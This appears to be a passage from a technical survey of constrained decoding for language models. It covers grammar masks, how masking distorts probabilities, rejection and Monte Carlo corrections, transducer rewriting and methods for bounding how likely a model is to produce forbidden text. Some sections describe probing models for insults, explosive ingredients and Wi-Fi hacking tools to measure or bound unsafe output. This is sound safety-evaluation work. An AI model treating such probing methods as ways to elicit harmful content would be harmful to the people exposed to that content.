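Koo and colleagues show that composition with T_V also works for pushdown automata. A single token can change the stack several times. For example, the token "))" removes two symbols, so it is valid only if at least two brackets are open. The valid tokens therefore depend on the stack as well as the state, and because there are infinitely many possible stacks, the program can't store a mask for each one.

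Determinization is also no longer automatic, since some pushdown automata have no deterministic equivalent. Koo and colleagues' program reports an error when a grammar isn't deterministic, and the grammar's author has to rewrite it. Deterministic grammars can still describe the syntax of most programming languages.

Software for programming languages usually splits text into units such as names, numbers and brackets before it checks the grammar. In 2024, Outlines didn't let tokens cross the boundaries between these units when it enforced a grammar. This restriction can distort the ranking of outputs, as in the "foo(123)" example. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) solves this by tracking which part of a unit each token covers.

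Many programs work out at least some of the valid tokens during generation. XGrammar lists in advance the tokens that are always valid or always invalid in each state, and checks only the remaining ones against the stack during generation. LLGuidance arranges the vocabulary in a trie, so when it rejects the beginning of a token, it can skip every other token that begins the same way.

Li and colleagues do all these checks in advance. They prove that, for any token, the stacks on which it is valid form a regular language, so a finite automaton can read the stack and decide whether the token is valid. They merge the automata for all the tokens into one, which reads the stack once and finds a stored mask. If the vocabulary consists of "(", ")" and "))", this automaton only has to distinguish stacks with no symbols, one symbol, and two or more, so three masks are enough for any depth of nesting.

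A limit on output length, such as a token budget, makes the stack unnecessary in principle. Koo and colleagues note that an output of at most 100 characters can have no more than 50 matching pairs, which a finite automaton can count. But the pushdown automaton is usually more compact.

### Speed in 2024 and 2026

Koo and colleagues compared their system with version 0.0.34 of Outlines in 2024. They ran both on the same workstation with the vocabulary of Google's Gemma models and averaged ten runs:

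| Constraint | Speedup in compilation | Speedup per token |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of seven color names | 7,970× | 29.5× |
| Date and time | 7,110× | 24.3× |
| Internet address | 6,850× | 26.1× |
| Quoted text | 13,400× | 6.5× |
| JSON object | 7,240× | 33.6× |

Outlines took tens of seconds to compile the JSON constraint, while the system by Koo and colleagues took a few milliseconds, fast enough to build new filters on demand. They attribute most of this speedup to OpenFST, a highly optimized library of transducer algorithms. Their system was also faster per token, but this made little practical difference because both systems took far less time than the model itself. These comparisons describe old software; *XGrammar-2* (2026) tested version 0.2.11 of Outlines.

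Koo and colleagues also asked two Gemma models difficult multiple-choice science questions and told them to answer in a particular JSON format. With the filter, the proportion of answers in the right format rose from 0.09 to 1.0 for Gemma-2B and from 0.65 to 1.0 for Gemma-7B. The test did not measure whether the answers were correct.

In 2026, Li and colleagues compared five programs on grammars that need a stack. They fed each program the same existing texts, token by token, and measured how long it took to compute each mask. Their tests included 1,000 samples of Java code and 1,000 JSON formats. These are the average times in milliseconds per token, with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3:

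| Program | Java, Llama 3 | Java, Gemma 3 | JSON, Llama 3 | JSON, Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 310 | 649 | 26.3 | 54.2 |
| Formatron | 394 | 696 | failed | failed |
| GreatGramma | 21.4 | 43.2 | 8.6 | 25.7 |
| LLGuidance | 1.35 | 1.80 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.0024 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 |

The program by Li and colleagues takes about the same time regardless of the grammar or vocabulary size. But it needs a lot of preparation for complex grammars, although a model's developer could do this once and share the results. The comparison leaves out the system by Koo and colleagues because it has no open-source version.

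Simple constraints give a different ranking. Xu and Bouyarmane measured the time per mask for a list of 1,000 permitted strings. Their own trie took 0.00065 milliseconds, XGrammar 0.0058 and LLGuidance 0.085. XGrammar was about 15 times as fast as LLGuidance on this list, but hundreds of times slower on the JSON formats in the other test.

These differences matter most when a server handles many requests at once. In Xu and Bouyarmane's tests, the model took about 10 milliseconds to produce the next token for every request in a batch of 128. Computing the masks added 3.7 milliseconds with LLGuidance, 0.8 with XGrammar and 0.01 with the trie.

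Li and colleagues also checked whether the programs enforced the grammars correctly. Most programs handled over 99% of the samples correctly, but Formatron rejected about a third of the valid database queries, apparently because it didn't accept alternative names for columns. LLGuidance could not process the grammar for the programming language Go.

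## Why blocking tokens changes the probabilities of what remains

Masking guarantees that every finished output is permitted, but it also changes the relative probabilities of the permitted outputs. For example, a model writes two tokens. The first is *a* with probability 0.6 or *b* with probability 0.4, and the second is *x* or *y*. The probability of *y* is 0.05 after *a* and 0.9 after *b*. The filter bans *x*.

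| Output | Model alone | Masking | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ax | 57% | 0 | 0 |
| ay | 3% | 60% | 7.7% |
| bx | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| by | 36% | 40% | 92.3% |

Conditioning deletes the two outputs with x and divides the probabilities of the other two by their total, 0.39, so "by" is still twelve times as likely as "ay". Masking doesn't affect the first token, because both a and b can lead to a permitted output. It then forces the second token to be y, which makes "ay" more likely than "by". A greedy decoder with this mask would always output "ay".

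For a permitted output x, conditioning gives the probability

p(x | P) = p(x) / p(P)

and masking gives

q(x) = p(x) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ)

Here p(P) is the total probability of all permitted outputs, and Zₜ is the total probability of the tokens that the mask permits at step t. Conditioning divides the probability of every permitted output by p(P), while masking divides each output's probability by the product of its Zₜ values, which is smallest where the mask removed the most probability. In the example, conditioning therefore makes both outputs about 2.6 times as likely, while masking makes "ay" 20 times as likely and "by" only 1.1 times.

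Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* that masking with a grammar distorts a model's distribution this way. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the result to speculative decoding, where a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them.

The distortion can be much larger in longer outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model writes five random binary digits, and the filter permits 00000 and all 16 strings that begin with 1. Conditioning gives each of the 17 strings a probability of 1/17. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because the model starts with 0 half the time and the mask then allows only zeros.

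### The missing backward weight

A program could condition one token at a time if it knew the backward weight β of each prefix, the total probability of all permitted ways to finish from there:

p(token | prefix, P) = p(token | prefix) · β(prefix + token) / β(prefix)

In the example, β is 0.05 after a, 0.9 after b and 0.39 at the start. The probability of a should therefore fall from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.05 / 0.39, or about 0.077. Weight pushing makes this correction in a speech recognizer's grammar. Masking only checks whether β is zero and treats every other value as if it were 1.

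A neural model has a different backward weight for every prefix. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that no efficient algorithm can compute this weight exactly in general, unless a whole class of very hard counting problems can also be solved efficiently. The proof uses an artificial model that writes m random binary digits, which stand for the truth values of m variables in a logical formula. If these values satisfy the formula, the model stops; otherwise it writes one more token and then stops. The probability that it writes exactly m digits and nothing else is therefore the number of solutions to the formula divided by 2ᵐ. A program that could compute this probability could also count the solutions.

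The filter in this proof only checks the output's length, which a small finite automaton can do, so the difficulty comes from the model.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out good estimates for the models people use. It also doesn't rule out exact sampling, which doesn't require knowing any backward weights.

### Rejecting outputs

The simplest way to get exact samples is rejection sampling. The program generates a whole output without a filter, checks it, and starts again if the output breaks the rule. The average number of attempts is 1/p(P), or about 2.6 in the example.

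Rejection can take many attempts when outputs are long. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Approximately Aligned Decoding* that if each token has a probability p of causing an error, an output of d tokens needs 1/(1 − p)ᵈ attempts on average. With a 1% error rate and 500 tokens, that is about 152 attempts. But if only one output in a thousand contains a banned word, rejection adds just 0.1% to the computation. Rejection is then hard to improve on, provided that users can wait until the program has checked the whole output.

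Adaptive rejection avoids repeating the same mistakes. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) uses a method called CARS, which stops an output as soon as a filter catches it. CARS then sets the probability of that branch to zero and adjusts the probabilities of the earlier tokens to match. In the example, rejecting "ax" once removes 0.57 from the probability of "a". That leaves "a" with 0.03 of the remaining 0.43, so its probability on the next attempt is 7%.

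Kim and colleagues applied CARS to several tasks, including summarizing workplace conversations without revealing names. They collected summaries that revealed names, and a larger model wrote short programs to recognize the patterns in them, such as "approved by" followed by a name. Used as filters, these programs caught between 56% and 95% of the leaking summaries, depending on which model wrote them. CARS can't remove the leaks that the filters miss.

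Park and colleagues' own method, ASAp, adds adaptive correction to masking. According to *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, it starts out identical to masking and gradually converges to the model's conditioned distribution. It first estimates the backward weight of every valid prefix as 1, then lowers the estimates for the prefixes it visits after each output. If the first output in the example is "ay", ASAp lowers its estimate for "a" to 0.05, the share of the probability after "a" that is usable. From then on it chooses "a" 7% of the time, and once it has also visited "b", its probabilities are exact.

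A real model has far more prefixes to visit, and *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. Özgü and colleagues limited it to 100 samples on each of 14 small grammars for logical formulas. On average, its distribution was still further from the conditioned distribution than plain masking's was, and each output took 16.6 seconds instead of 3.0. With a full grammar for database queries, one output took about 84 minutes.

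Melcer and colleagues propose a compromise called AprAD. When an output breaks the rule, AprAD usually goes back only a few tokens, whereas their implementation of ASAp starts again from the beginning. They tested both on a simulated model that writes three letters, each A, B or C with equal probability. When they banned 23 of the 27 possible outputs, ASAp ran the model 3.6 times for every token in the final output, and AprAD ran it 2.1 times. In nearly all their tests, AprAD's probabilities were closer than masking's to those produced by conditioning, but they were not exact.

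### Estimating the weight in advance

All these methods repeat much of their work for every new prompt. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small program, SHIM, to estimate backward weights. They generate 1,000 outputs without a filter and record whether each is valid. SHIM then learns to predict validity from the next token and the grammar checker's state. During generation, it multiplies the probability of each permitted token by the estimate for that token. The hard constraint still holds because SHIM never restores a token the mask has removed.

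The simpler of two full versions of SHIM came closer to conditioning than masking did on 12 of the 14 small grammars. It took 2.5 seconds per output, slightly less than masking, probably because it avoided choices that force a long completion. The results on four database queries were more mixed.

SHIM would probably help less with a blocklist than with a grammar. A grammar checker's state contains a lot of information about how an output might continue, but a blocklist filter's state usually records only that the last few characters don't begin a banned word. Whether the model is about to write a slur depends mostly on the topic, which the filter doesn't track.

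*GrammarRL* (2026) changes the model itself. During training, the model generates outputs under the mask and receives a reward for each complete output, so it can learn to avoid first tokens that lead to poor completions. The trained model doesn't preserve the original model's relative probabilities.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the probabilities by generating several outputs at the same time, each called a particle while it is incomplete. In the simplest version, the program extends every particle by one token with masking, then multiplies the particle's weight by Z, the share of the probability that the mask left. It then redraws the particles in proportion to their weights, so it copies heavy particles and drops light ones.

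Suppose six of ten particles begin with "a" and four with "b". After the second token, the six each have a weight of 0.05 and the four each have a weight of 0.9. The totals are 0.3 and 3.6, so the program picks "ay" with a probability of 7.7%, the same probability that conditioning gives.

The correction is weaker with fewer particles, because they may all begin with "a". One particle gives "ay" 60% of the time, as plain masking does. Two particles give it 39% of the time, and four give it 20%. The result approaches the conditioned distribution as the number of particles grows, but the program has to run the model for each one.

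The weights also require Z, which can be slow to compute if the filter has to check every token in the vocabulary. The method in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin and LeBrun, 2025) draws tokens and checks only those, which takes orders of magnitude fewer checks. It also estimates the weights needed to correct the probabilities. The number of checks depends on how much the filter changes the model's distribution, so a model that already follows the rule needs few. This reduction matters much less with a finite automaton, because a program can store the masks in advance.

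### A finite-state copy of the model

Another approach is to approximate the neural model with a finite-state one, such as a hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits one token at each step. Both the token and the next state depend only on the current state. The model is therefore a weighted finite automaton, and a program can compose it with a filter just as a speech recognizer composes a lexicon with a grammar.

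To build such a copy, a program generates many outputs from the neural model and fits a hidden Markov model to them. Each state of the composition is a pair (h, q), where h is a hidden state and q is a filter state. If the output must have n tokens, counting any padding at the end, and the filter is deterministic, the backward weight after t tokens is

βₜ(h, q) = Σ A(h, h′) · B(h′, v) · βₜ₊₁(h′, δ(q, v))

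The sum runs over every next hidden state h′ and every token v. A is the probability of moving from h to h′, B is the probability that h′ emits v, and δ(q, v) is the filter's next state. At the end, βₙ is 1 if q is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. The program computes the earlier β values backward from βₙ and stores them before it generates the first token.

GeLaTo (2023) was the first system to guide a language model this way, but it could only require that certain keywords appear. Its successor, Ctrl-G, accepts any deterministic filter automaton. Dang and colleagues extended the approach to nondeterministic automata in 2026 and combined it with sequential Monte Carlo. Their program multiplies the neural model's next-token probabilities by those of the conditioned hidden Markov model, with an exponent that controls the influence of each.

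The backward weights are exact for the copy but only approximate for the neural model, though even rough estimates can help. If the copy's backward weights in the example were 0.1 after *a* and 0.8 after *b*, instead of 0.05 and 0.9, multiplying the model's first-token probabilities by them and renormalizing would give token *a* a probability of 16%, much closer to the correct 7.7% than masking's 60%. A poor copy can't let a banned output through, because the filter automaton still determines which tokens have zero probability.

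Melcer and colleagues warn that this method's estimates tend to become inaccurate when almost any continuation quickly leads to an error. The filter has to be a finite automaton, so the method also can't directly enforce a grammar that allows unlimited nesting.

### Running out of tokens

Plain masking can also leave an output incomplete when there is a token budget, as with the model that keeps opening brackets until it reaches the length limit. With a budget of four tokens, the mask still permits a third opening bracket after "((", which leaves only one token to close three brackets.

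Dang and colleagues fix this with a simpler version of the backward calculation that uses only ones and zeros. For each number of remaining tokens, a filter state gets a one if the output can still reach an accepting state within that number, and a zero otherwise. The budget-aware mask then blocks any token that leads to a state marked zero. In the bracket example, it permits only a closing bracket after "((". This guarantees a complete output if one exists within the budget, but like plain masking, it doesn't account for how likely the possible completions are.

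They tested the methods with Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 function-calling tasks. In each task, the model had to call one of the available software functions with the right arguments in at most 128 tokens. The table shows how often the output met the constraint with four particles, and how much each method slowed generation compared with no filter:

| Method | JSON format | Python-like format | Slowdown |
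|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 95.26% | 98.12% | 1.08× |
| Budget-aware masking | 100% | 100% | 1.10× |
| Hidden Markov model and automaton | 100% | 100% | 3.11× to 10.2× |

With 16 particles, masking in the JSON format rose only to 95.40%. The budget-aware mask works better than using more particles and adds almost nothing to the running time.

The benefit of the hidden Markov model is less clear. With 16 particles, it raised the share of correct JSON calls from 69.7% with masking to 71.6%. On database queries, it scored 67.9% with four particles, compared with 65.4% for masking and 66.8% for budget-aware masking. With one particle, it scored 56.2%, below the 59.8% for masking. The slowdown ranges from 3.11 times with 1,024 hidden states to 10.2 times with 16,384. Generating two million samples to train the hidden Markov model took about two hours on a graphics processor, and training took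 up to three more.

The budget-aware mask is an obvious improvement when the model must complete a format. The hidden Markov model is worth the overhead only if the relative probabilities of the permitted outputs matter a great deal.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models predict every missing token separately in each round, then keep some of them and predict the rest again. A mask for each position is therefore not enough to enforce a filter. For example, a filter that accepts only valid numbers accepts both "1." and ".1", so the masks must allow "." in either position, and choosing each position separately could produce "..".

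A diffusion language model makes its predictions within a round independently, so a program can compute the backward weights without a hidden Markov copy of the model. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, published in July 2026, describes a method that weights the filter's arcs at each position by the model's predictions for that position. A backward pass then gives the exact weight of every filter state at every position.

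The method raised the accuracy of the diffusion model Dream-7B on a set of function-calling tasks from 63.9% to 71.5% with greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable tokens. With sampling, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 69.0%, because only 31% of the unfiltered outputs had been in the right format. The filter made almost no difference to the accuracy of greedy decoding on mathematical word problems, where it controlled only how the model wrote its expressions.

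Processing the positions one after another more than doubled the running time. A faster version first chooses the filter state in the middle of the text. Given that state, the two halves are independent, so the program can divide each half again and process the parts in parallel. This reduced the slowdown to 4%.

Sampling exactly in each round is still not the same as conditioning the whole process. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three positions, where the filter requires any number of a's followed by at least one b. The last position is already b, and the model fills in the middle position next. It initially gives a and b equal probability everywhere. If the middle token is a, the first must also be a, which has probability 0.5. If the middle token is b, any first token is valid. The program therefore chooses a for the middle with probability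 0.5 / 1.5, or 33%.

But once the middle token is a, the model runs again and predicts a for the first position with probability 0.9. The correct probability of a in the middle was therefore 0.9 / 1.9, or 47%. The program's backward weight was exact for the old predictions but wrong for the new ones. Thimmaiah and colleagues correct this with sequential Monte Carlo, weighting each particle by the ratio of the new backward weight to the old. They prove that this targets the right distribution, but the model has to run for every particle in every round. The error does not occur if the model fills in all positions in a single round.

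### What replaces the banned text

The distortion is most serious for a safety filter when the model is very likely to write something banned. After a prefix that nearly always leads to a banned word, Z is very small, so the mask greatly increases the probability of the remaining tokens. In an example from Melcer and colleagues, a model writes two letters, each A or B, and the filter bans "AA". Masking moves all the probability of "AA" to "AB". Even if B had a probability of only 0.0001 after A, the output would be "AB" half the time.

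They also asked Mistral 7B to write short texts without a particular vowel. When the model had to summarize the history of artificial intelligence without the letter "a", masking led to misspellings such as "computionl modeles" and let through Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. A normalizing transducer could catch the Cyrillic letters, but the mask would push the model toward the next-closest spelling. ASAp produced only the title "History of Intelligence", while AprAD wrote fluent sentences without the letter.

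The results can be just as bad when a filter over-blocks. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) studied a TypeScript filter that rejects calls to functions defined later in the program, although the language allows them. In one task, the model began a call to "isPalindrome", which it would normally have defined afterwards. The filter blocked the name after the model had written "is", so the model completed it as "isNaN", an existing function that tests for something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time or tokens.

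On one set of programming tasks, the filter reduced the share of correct programs by Qwen2.5 32B from 82.3% to 72.3%. In tests with TOML, a format for configuration files, a more complete filter that permitted every valid file improved correctness by 2.5% to 54%, depending on the model. Removing features from that filter reduced correctness by up to 97%. Kim and colleagues' filters also reject some valid outputs, but they are designed to reject only those the model rarely writes, which does much less damage.

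Conditioning would avoid many of these failures by making a prefix unlikely before it leads to a dead end. It still wouldn't make a safety filter safe when most of the model's answers are banned. If a filter bans 99.9% of the answers the model would give to a prompt, conditioning makes each remaining answer a thousand times as likely, including paraphrases of the banned ones.

Replacing every banned output with a fixed refusal avoids this problem. In the two-token example, "ay" stays at 3% and "by" at 36%, and the user sees the refusal 61% of the time. No other permitted output becomes more likely than it was without the filter. However, the system must hold back the text until it has finished checking it, and a refusal doesn't help a program that needs a date or a function call.

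## Rewriting outputs and measuring how likely a forbidden one is

A transducer can replace a banned string instead of blocking it. In an example from *Transducing Language Models*, the transducer copies the model's text but replaces "bad" with "ungood", as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. It holds back "b" or "ba" until the following characters complete "bad" or rule it out, so the text appears at most two characters late.

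Unlike masking, rewriting can't make the model misspell words, because the model continues from its own "bad" while the user sees "ungood". Rewriting only helps if the replacement is acceptable, and most readers can easily work out that "ungood" stands for "bad".

A rule that replaces "bad" with "ungood" also turns "badge" into "ungoodge", unless the engineer adds word-boundary conditions. A rule that deletes a banned string can create a new one, since deleting "bad" from "babadd" leaves "bad". Engineers can test for this beforehand by composing the transducer with an automaton that accepts every text containing "bad". If the composed machine has no accepting path, no input can produce a banned output. The "ungood" rule passes this test because no part of "ungood" can combine with the surrounding text to spell "bad".

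### The probability of a rewritten text

Sampling from the rewritten model is easy: generate a text, then rewrite it. Calculating the probability of a particular rewritten text y is harder, because several original texts may lead to it. If f is the rewriting rule, the probability is a sum over all of them:

p′(y) = Σ p(x) over every x with f(x) = y

The output "ungood" can come from two original texts, "ungood" and "bad". A rule that converts everything to lowercase allows many more originals. The output "ab" can come from "AB", "Ab", "aB" or "ab", and an output of n letters can come from 2ⁿ originals, which is over a million for 20 letters. Each original may also split into tokens in several ways.

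Generating rewritten text one symbol at a time, or continuing from a given beginning y, requires the total probability of all rewritten texts that begin with y. *Transducing Language Models* calls the set of original texts whose rewritten version begins with y the precover of y. This set is usually infinite. For lowercasing, the precover of "ab" contains every text that begins with "ab", "aB", "Ab" or "AB". Leaving the end symbol's factor out of a text's probability gives the total probability of all texts that begin with that text, so the infinite sum reduces to four terms.

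The "ungood" rule is more complicated. The text "ba" is in the precover of "ba", and so is "bar", but "bad" is not, because its rewritten version begins with "un". The program therefore can't simply use the total probability of all texts that begin with "ba". The paper splits the precover into two parts. The quotient Q(y) contains the shortest original strings that lead to y however they continue. The remainder R(y) contains the complete texts in the precover that don't begin with any string in the quotient. Writing P(x) for the probability that a text begins with x, and p(x) for the probability that the text is exactly x, the formula is

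P′(y) = Σ P(x) over x in Q(y) + Σ p(x) over x in R(y)

For "ba", the quotient contains "ba" followed by any character except d, and the remainder contains only "ba". Suppose the model begins with "ba" with probability 0.10, then writes d with probability 0.6, stops with probability 0.05, or writes some other character with probability 0.35. The quotient contributes 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.035 and the remainder 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, so the rewritten text begins with "ba" with probability 0.04. The other 0.06 moves to texts that begin with "ungood". Masking the d instead would leave the probability of "ba" at 0.10.

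### Exact sums and pruned sums

To find the quotient and remainder, the program composes the transducer with an automaton that accepts every text beginning with y, then keeps the input side. Engineers use the same construction to place a normalizing transducer before a filter. The program determinizes the result, which accepts exactly the precover, and then tries original strings in order of length. If the machine accepts every extension of a string, the program adds the string to the quotient and stops extending it. If the machine accepts the string but not all its extensions, the program adds it to the remainder and keeps extending it. The program drops any string that cannot lead to an accepted text.

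This gives an exact answer if the quotient and remainder are finite, but often they aren't. For example, a transducer that deletes hyphens has an infinite quotient for "b", which contains "b", "-b", "--b" and so on. When the sets are infinite or too large, the program drops the least probable candidates at each step, up to a chosen share of the total. Every string it keeps belongs to the precover, so the result can be too low but never too high.

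The paper tests this method on three conversions. The first turns a model's tokens into bytes. The second turns them into words by the rules of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English. For instance, those rules separate a comma from the word before it unless a digit follows. The third turns DNA into amino acids. Three letters of DNA encode one amino acid, and most amino acids have several codes, so the number of DNA sequences that could produce a given amino acid sequence multiplies as the sequence gets longer.

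| Conversion | Error, threshold 0.1 | Symbols per second | Error, threshold 0.001 | Symbols per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, tokens to bytes | 0.038 | 77 | 0.0015 | 6.5 |
| GPT-2 Large, tokens to words | 0.0039 | 27 | 0.00006 | 2.0 |
| DNA model, DNA to amino acids | 0.028 | 9.6 | 0.00007 | 1.8 |

The threshold is the share of probability the program may drop. The error is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two next-symbol distributions, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1. The reference is the same method with a stricter threshold, so these errors, which look small, leave out anything the reference run also missed. The paper compares the method with exact values only for the first ten bytes of one text, where no probability differed by more than 0.0000034.

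Greater accuracy requires much more computation. In the conversion to bytes, the average quotient for one paragraph grew from 62 strings at a threshold of 0.1 to about 36,000 at 0.00001, and the largest had over two million. At that threshold GPT-2 processed 0.19 bytes per second, so a paragraph of 1,000 characters would take about an hour and a half. A specialized program that only converts tokens to bytes processed 38 bytes per second, while the general method processed less than one at the same level of error. The amino-acid test was also limited, since its longest protein had only 12 amino acids.

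### Sampling instead of pruning

Pruning doesn't indicate how much probability it has lost. *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues, August 2026) replaces it with random selection. Suppose three candidates have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the program has room for two. Pruning always drops the third and loses 0.2. The new method always keeps the first and randomly chooses one of the others, the second with probability 0.6 or the third with probability 0.4. It then divides the randomly chosen candidate's weight by its selection probability. Both 0.3 / 0.6 and 0.2 / 0.4 equal 0.5, so the total remains 1.

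The estimates are unbiased, so their average over many runs approaches the true probability. The program keeps fewer candidates as the sum nears completion, and it is certain to stop even if the quotient is infinite.

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues used the new estimates to measure how much probability pruning had lost. When they converted ten paragraphs from GPT-2 tokens to words with a pruning threshold of 0.001, the pruned probability was too low for every paragraph, by a factor of about 1.3 to about 2,200. Tiny losses at each symbol can build up to errors of this size, so the errors are compatible with the small divergences in the table. They may not matter for predicting the next word. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues repeated a published analysis of reading times with the new estimates, and its conclusions did not change. But someone who wants to show that a model is very unlikely to write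 a particular text cannot rely on a figure that may be 2,000 times too low.

The new sampling method is also much faster when the probability is spread over many originals. In a test with amino acids, it reached the 200th position in about five seconds, while the pruned method passed the five-minute mark at the 13th. The test used a simple source model that predicts each DNA letter from the one before, so a neural model would take longer.

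The estimate from a single run can still be far from the true probability. Because the estimates are unbiased and never negative, a run has at most a one in ten chance of exceeding ten times the true value. There is no similar limit on how far a run can fall short, and underestimates are the dangerous errors when the text is forbidden.

### Searching for a forbidden pattern

A developer can also use composition to measure how likely an unfiltered model is to break a rule. They compose the model with an automaton that accepts every text containing the banned string "bad". Any continuation of a text that contains "bad" also contains it, so the remainder is empty. The quotient contains every string that ends with its first "bad", and the sum of these strings' probabilities is the probability that the model breaks the rule. This probability also helps the developer judge whether rejecting bad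 outputs would be practical.

The quotient is infinite here too, so with a neural model, measurements rely on searching part of it or on sampling.

*Validating Large Language Models with ReLM* (Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis, 2022) describes an early system for such searches. The user writes a regular expression, and ReLM converts it to an automaton over characters and then to one over tokens. ReLM can list the matching strings from most to least probable, using the kind of shortest-path algorithm that finds the best path in a speech recognizer's graph. It can also draw matches at random.

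Random sampling needs the same correction as masking. If the pattern matches "a", "b", "bb" and "bbb", choosing the first letter with equal chances produces "a" half the time, though it is only one of four strings. So when ReLM has to sample evenly from the possible prefixes of a text, it counts the strings each arc can lead to and chooses arcs in proportion to those counts. Each count is a backward weight computed as if every string had the same probability.

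Kuchnik and colleagues used ReLM to test whether GPT-2 XL could produce insults. They searched a large collection of web text for six strong insults, found 2,807 matching passages, and gave the model the text before each insult as a prompt. With the exact spelling and the canonical segmentation, the model could produce the insult for at most 37% of the prompts. Composing the pattern with a transducer that permits one changed character, and accepting every segmentation, raised the success rate to 91%. Testing only the exact spelling would therefore miss most of these cases, although some of the altered strings were no longer insults.

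The 91% figure reflects whether GPT-2 could insult the user, not how often it would. In this test the decoder kept only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, and a string counted as possible if all its tokens were among those kept. A possible string can still be extremely rare. If the decoder had kept every token, every string would have counted as possible.

Searching for the most probable matches works well for finding examples. When Kuchnik and colleagues looked for web addresses that GPT-2 had memorized, ReLM found valid ones 15 times as fast as the best random sampling. Adamson and Song (2025), in *Replicating ReLM Results*, found a speedup of about 10 times with a tenth as many samples. Both figures measure how quickly the system finds matches, not the total probability of a match.

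The choice of which segmentations to accept can also change a measurement. About 3% of the texts that GPT-2 generated without a prompt had a non-canonical segmentation. With canonical segmentations, ReLM found that the model associated women with medicine and men with computer science. When ReLM accepted every segmentation and sampled whole sentences, "art" was the dominant profession for both, largely because an unusual way of splitting the word "trained" was ten times as likely as the canonical one.

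### Adding up the probability

When outputs are short, a program can enumerate enough of them to account for nearly all the probability. Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026), in *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, explore possible outputs in order of length and add up the probabilities of those with a given property. They use this method on models that already have a filter, so the totals apply to the combination of model, filter and decoding settings.

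In one example, GPT-2 had to write a number between 0 and 1, and the filter permitted "0." followed by any digits. The decoder kept the 200 most probable tokens and then applied the filter. The model had a 43% probability of reaching a dead end, where none of the 200 tokens was valid. It could finish after 0.1 to 0.5, but after other numbers, such as 0.7, neither another digit nor the end symbol was among the 200. The dead ends came from combining the filter automaton with top-k sampling, since the automaton had none of its own. Applying the filter first would avoid them. Iturbide and colleagues instead go back one token, permanently ban the token that led to the dead end, and continue. Over repeated runs, the probability of failure falls toward zero, but the relative probabilities of the outputs change.

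They also asked Qwen3-4B for a number between −1 and 1. The probability of a valid answer was about 0.5, and the probability of a negative number was 0. When they asked for a positive integer, the model wrote a number with a decimal point 22% of the time. Each result comes from a single prompt, and the search stopped at four tokens, so it didn't count longer answers. The zero means only that the decoder couldn't reach a negative number within four tokens under its settings, which discarded all but the 20 most probable tokens and then the least likely of those.

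### Bounds on unsafe output

Long answers have far too many possibilities to add up. The usual alternative is to sample answers and count the harmful ones. If none of n answers is harmful, the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to calculate confidence intervals for proportions, gives an upper bound of

1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. After 1,000 harmless answers, the bound is about 0.4%. Bringing it down to one in a million would take about 3.7 million harmless answers in a row. The lower bound stays at zero until a harmful answer appears.

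In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a better lower bound. They assume a judge that can label a partial answer as harmful, and that a harmful answer remains harmful however it continues. This makes harmlessness a safety property in Schneider's sense. Their program explores the tree of possible answers and adds up the probabilities of the partial answers that the judge labels as harmful. The total can't exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, for the same reason that a pruned sum can't be too high.

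To find harmful beginnings quickly, the program uses the model's internal activations as a guide. It compares the average activations for 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers, then favors probable branches whose activations lie in the harmful direction. If the guide is poor, the bound is less useful but still correct.

In one test, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. They allowed each method to generate 1,000 tokens and limited answers to 128 tokens. At a temperature of 1, with the decoder keeping ten tokens per step, sampling found no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 5.2% on their probability, with 95% confidence. The tree search gave a lower bound of about four in ten million. The true probability could be anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000. The lower bound proves that the model can produce a harmful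 answer, which sampling had failed to show, but it doesn't show that such answers are rare.

To get an upper bound without this statistical uncertainty, the program would have to find harmless answers that together account for nearly all the probability, which is realistic for a short number but not for an answer of 128 tokens. The bounds also apply only to one prompt and one set of decoding settings. At a temperature of 0.2, the lower bound for the same prompt fell to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹.

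The judge in this test was a list of three chemical names. In another test, the prompt asked for software to break into a neighbor's Wi-Fi, and the judge counted any answer that named one of three tools. One counted answer contained a warning that hacking is illegal and then named Scapy, a general-purpose library for working with network traffic. The bound is mathematically sound, but it covers only the probability that a listed name appears. A neural classifier or a human could judge the content instead, but their mistakes would then carry over to the bound. The assumption that harmful text stays harmful may also fail with such a judge, because a later sentence can change what an earlier one means.

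## Why word-level filters miss meaning

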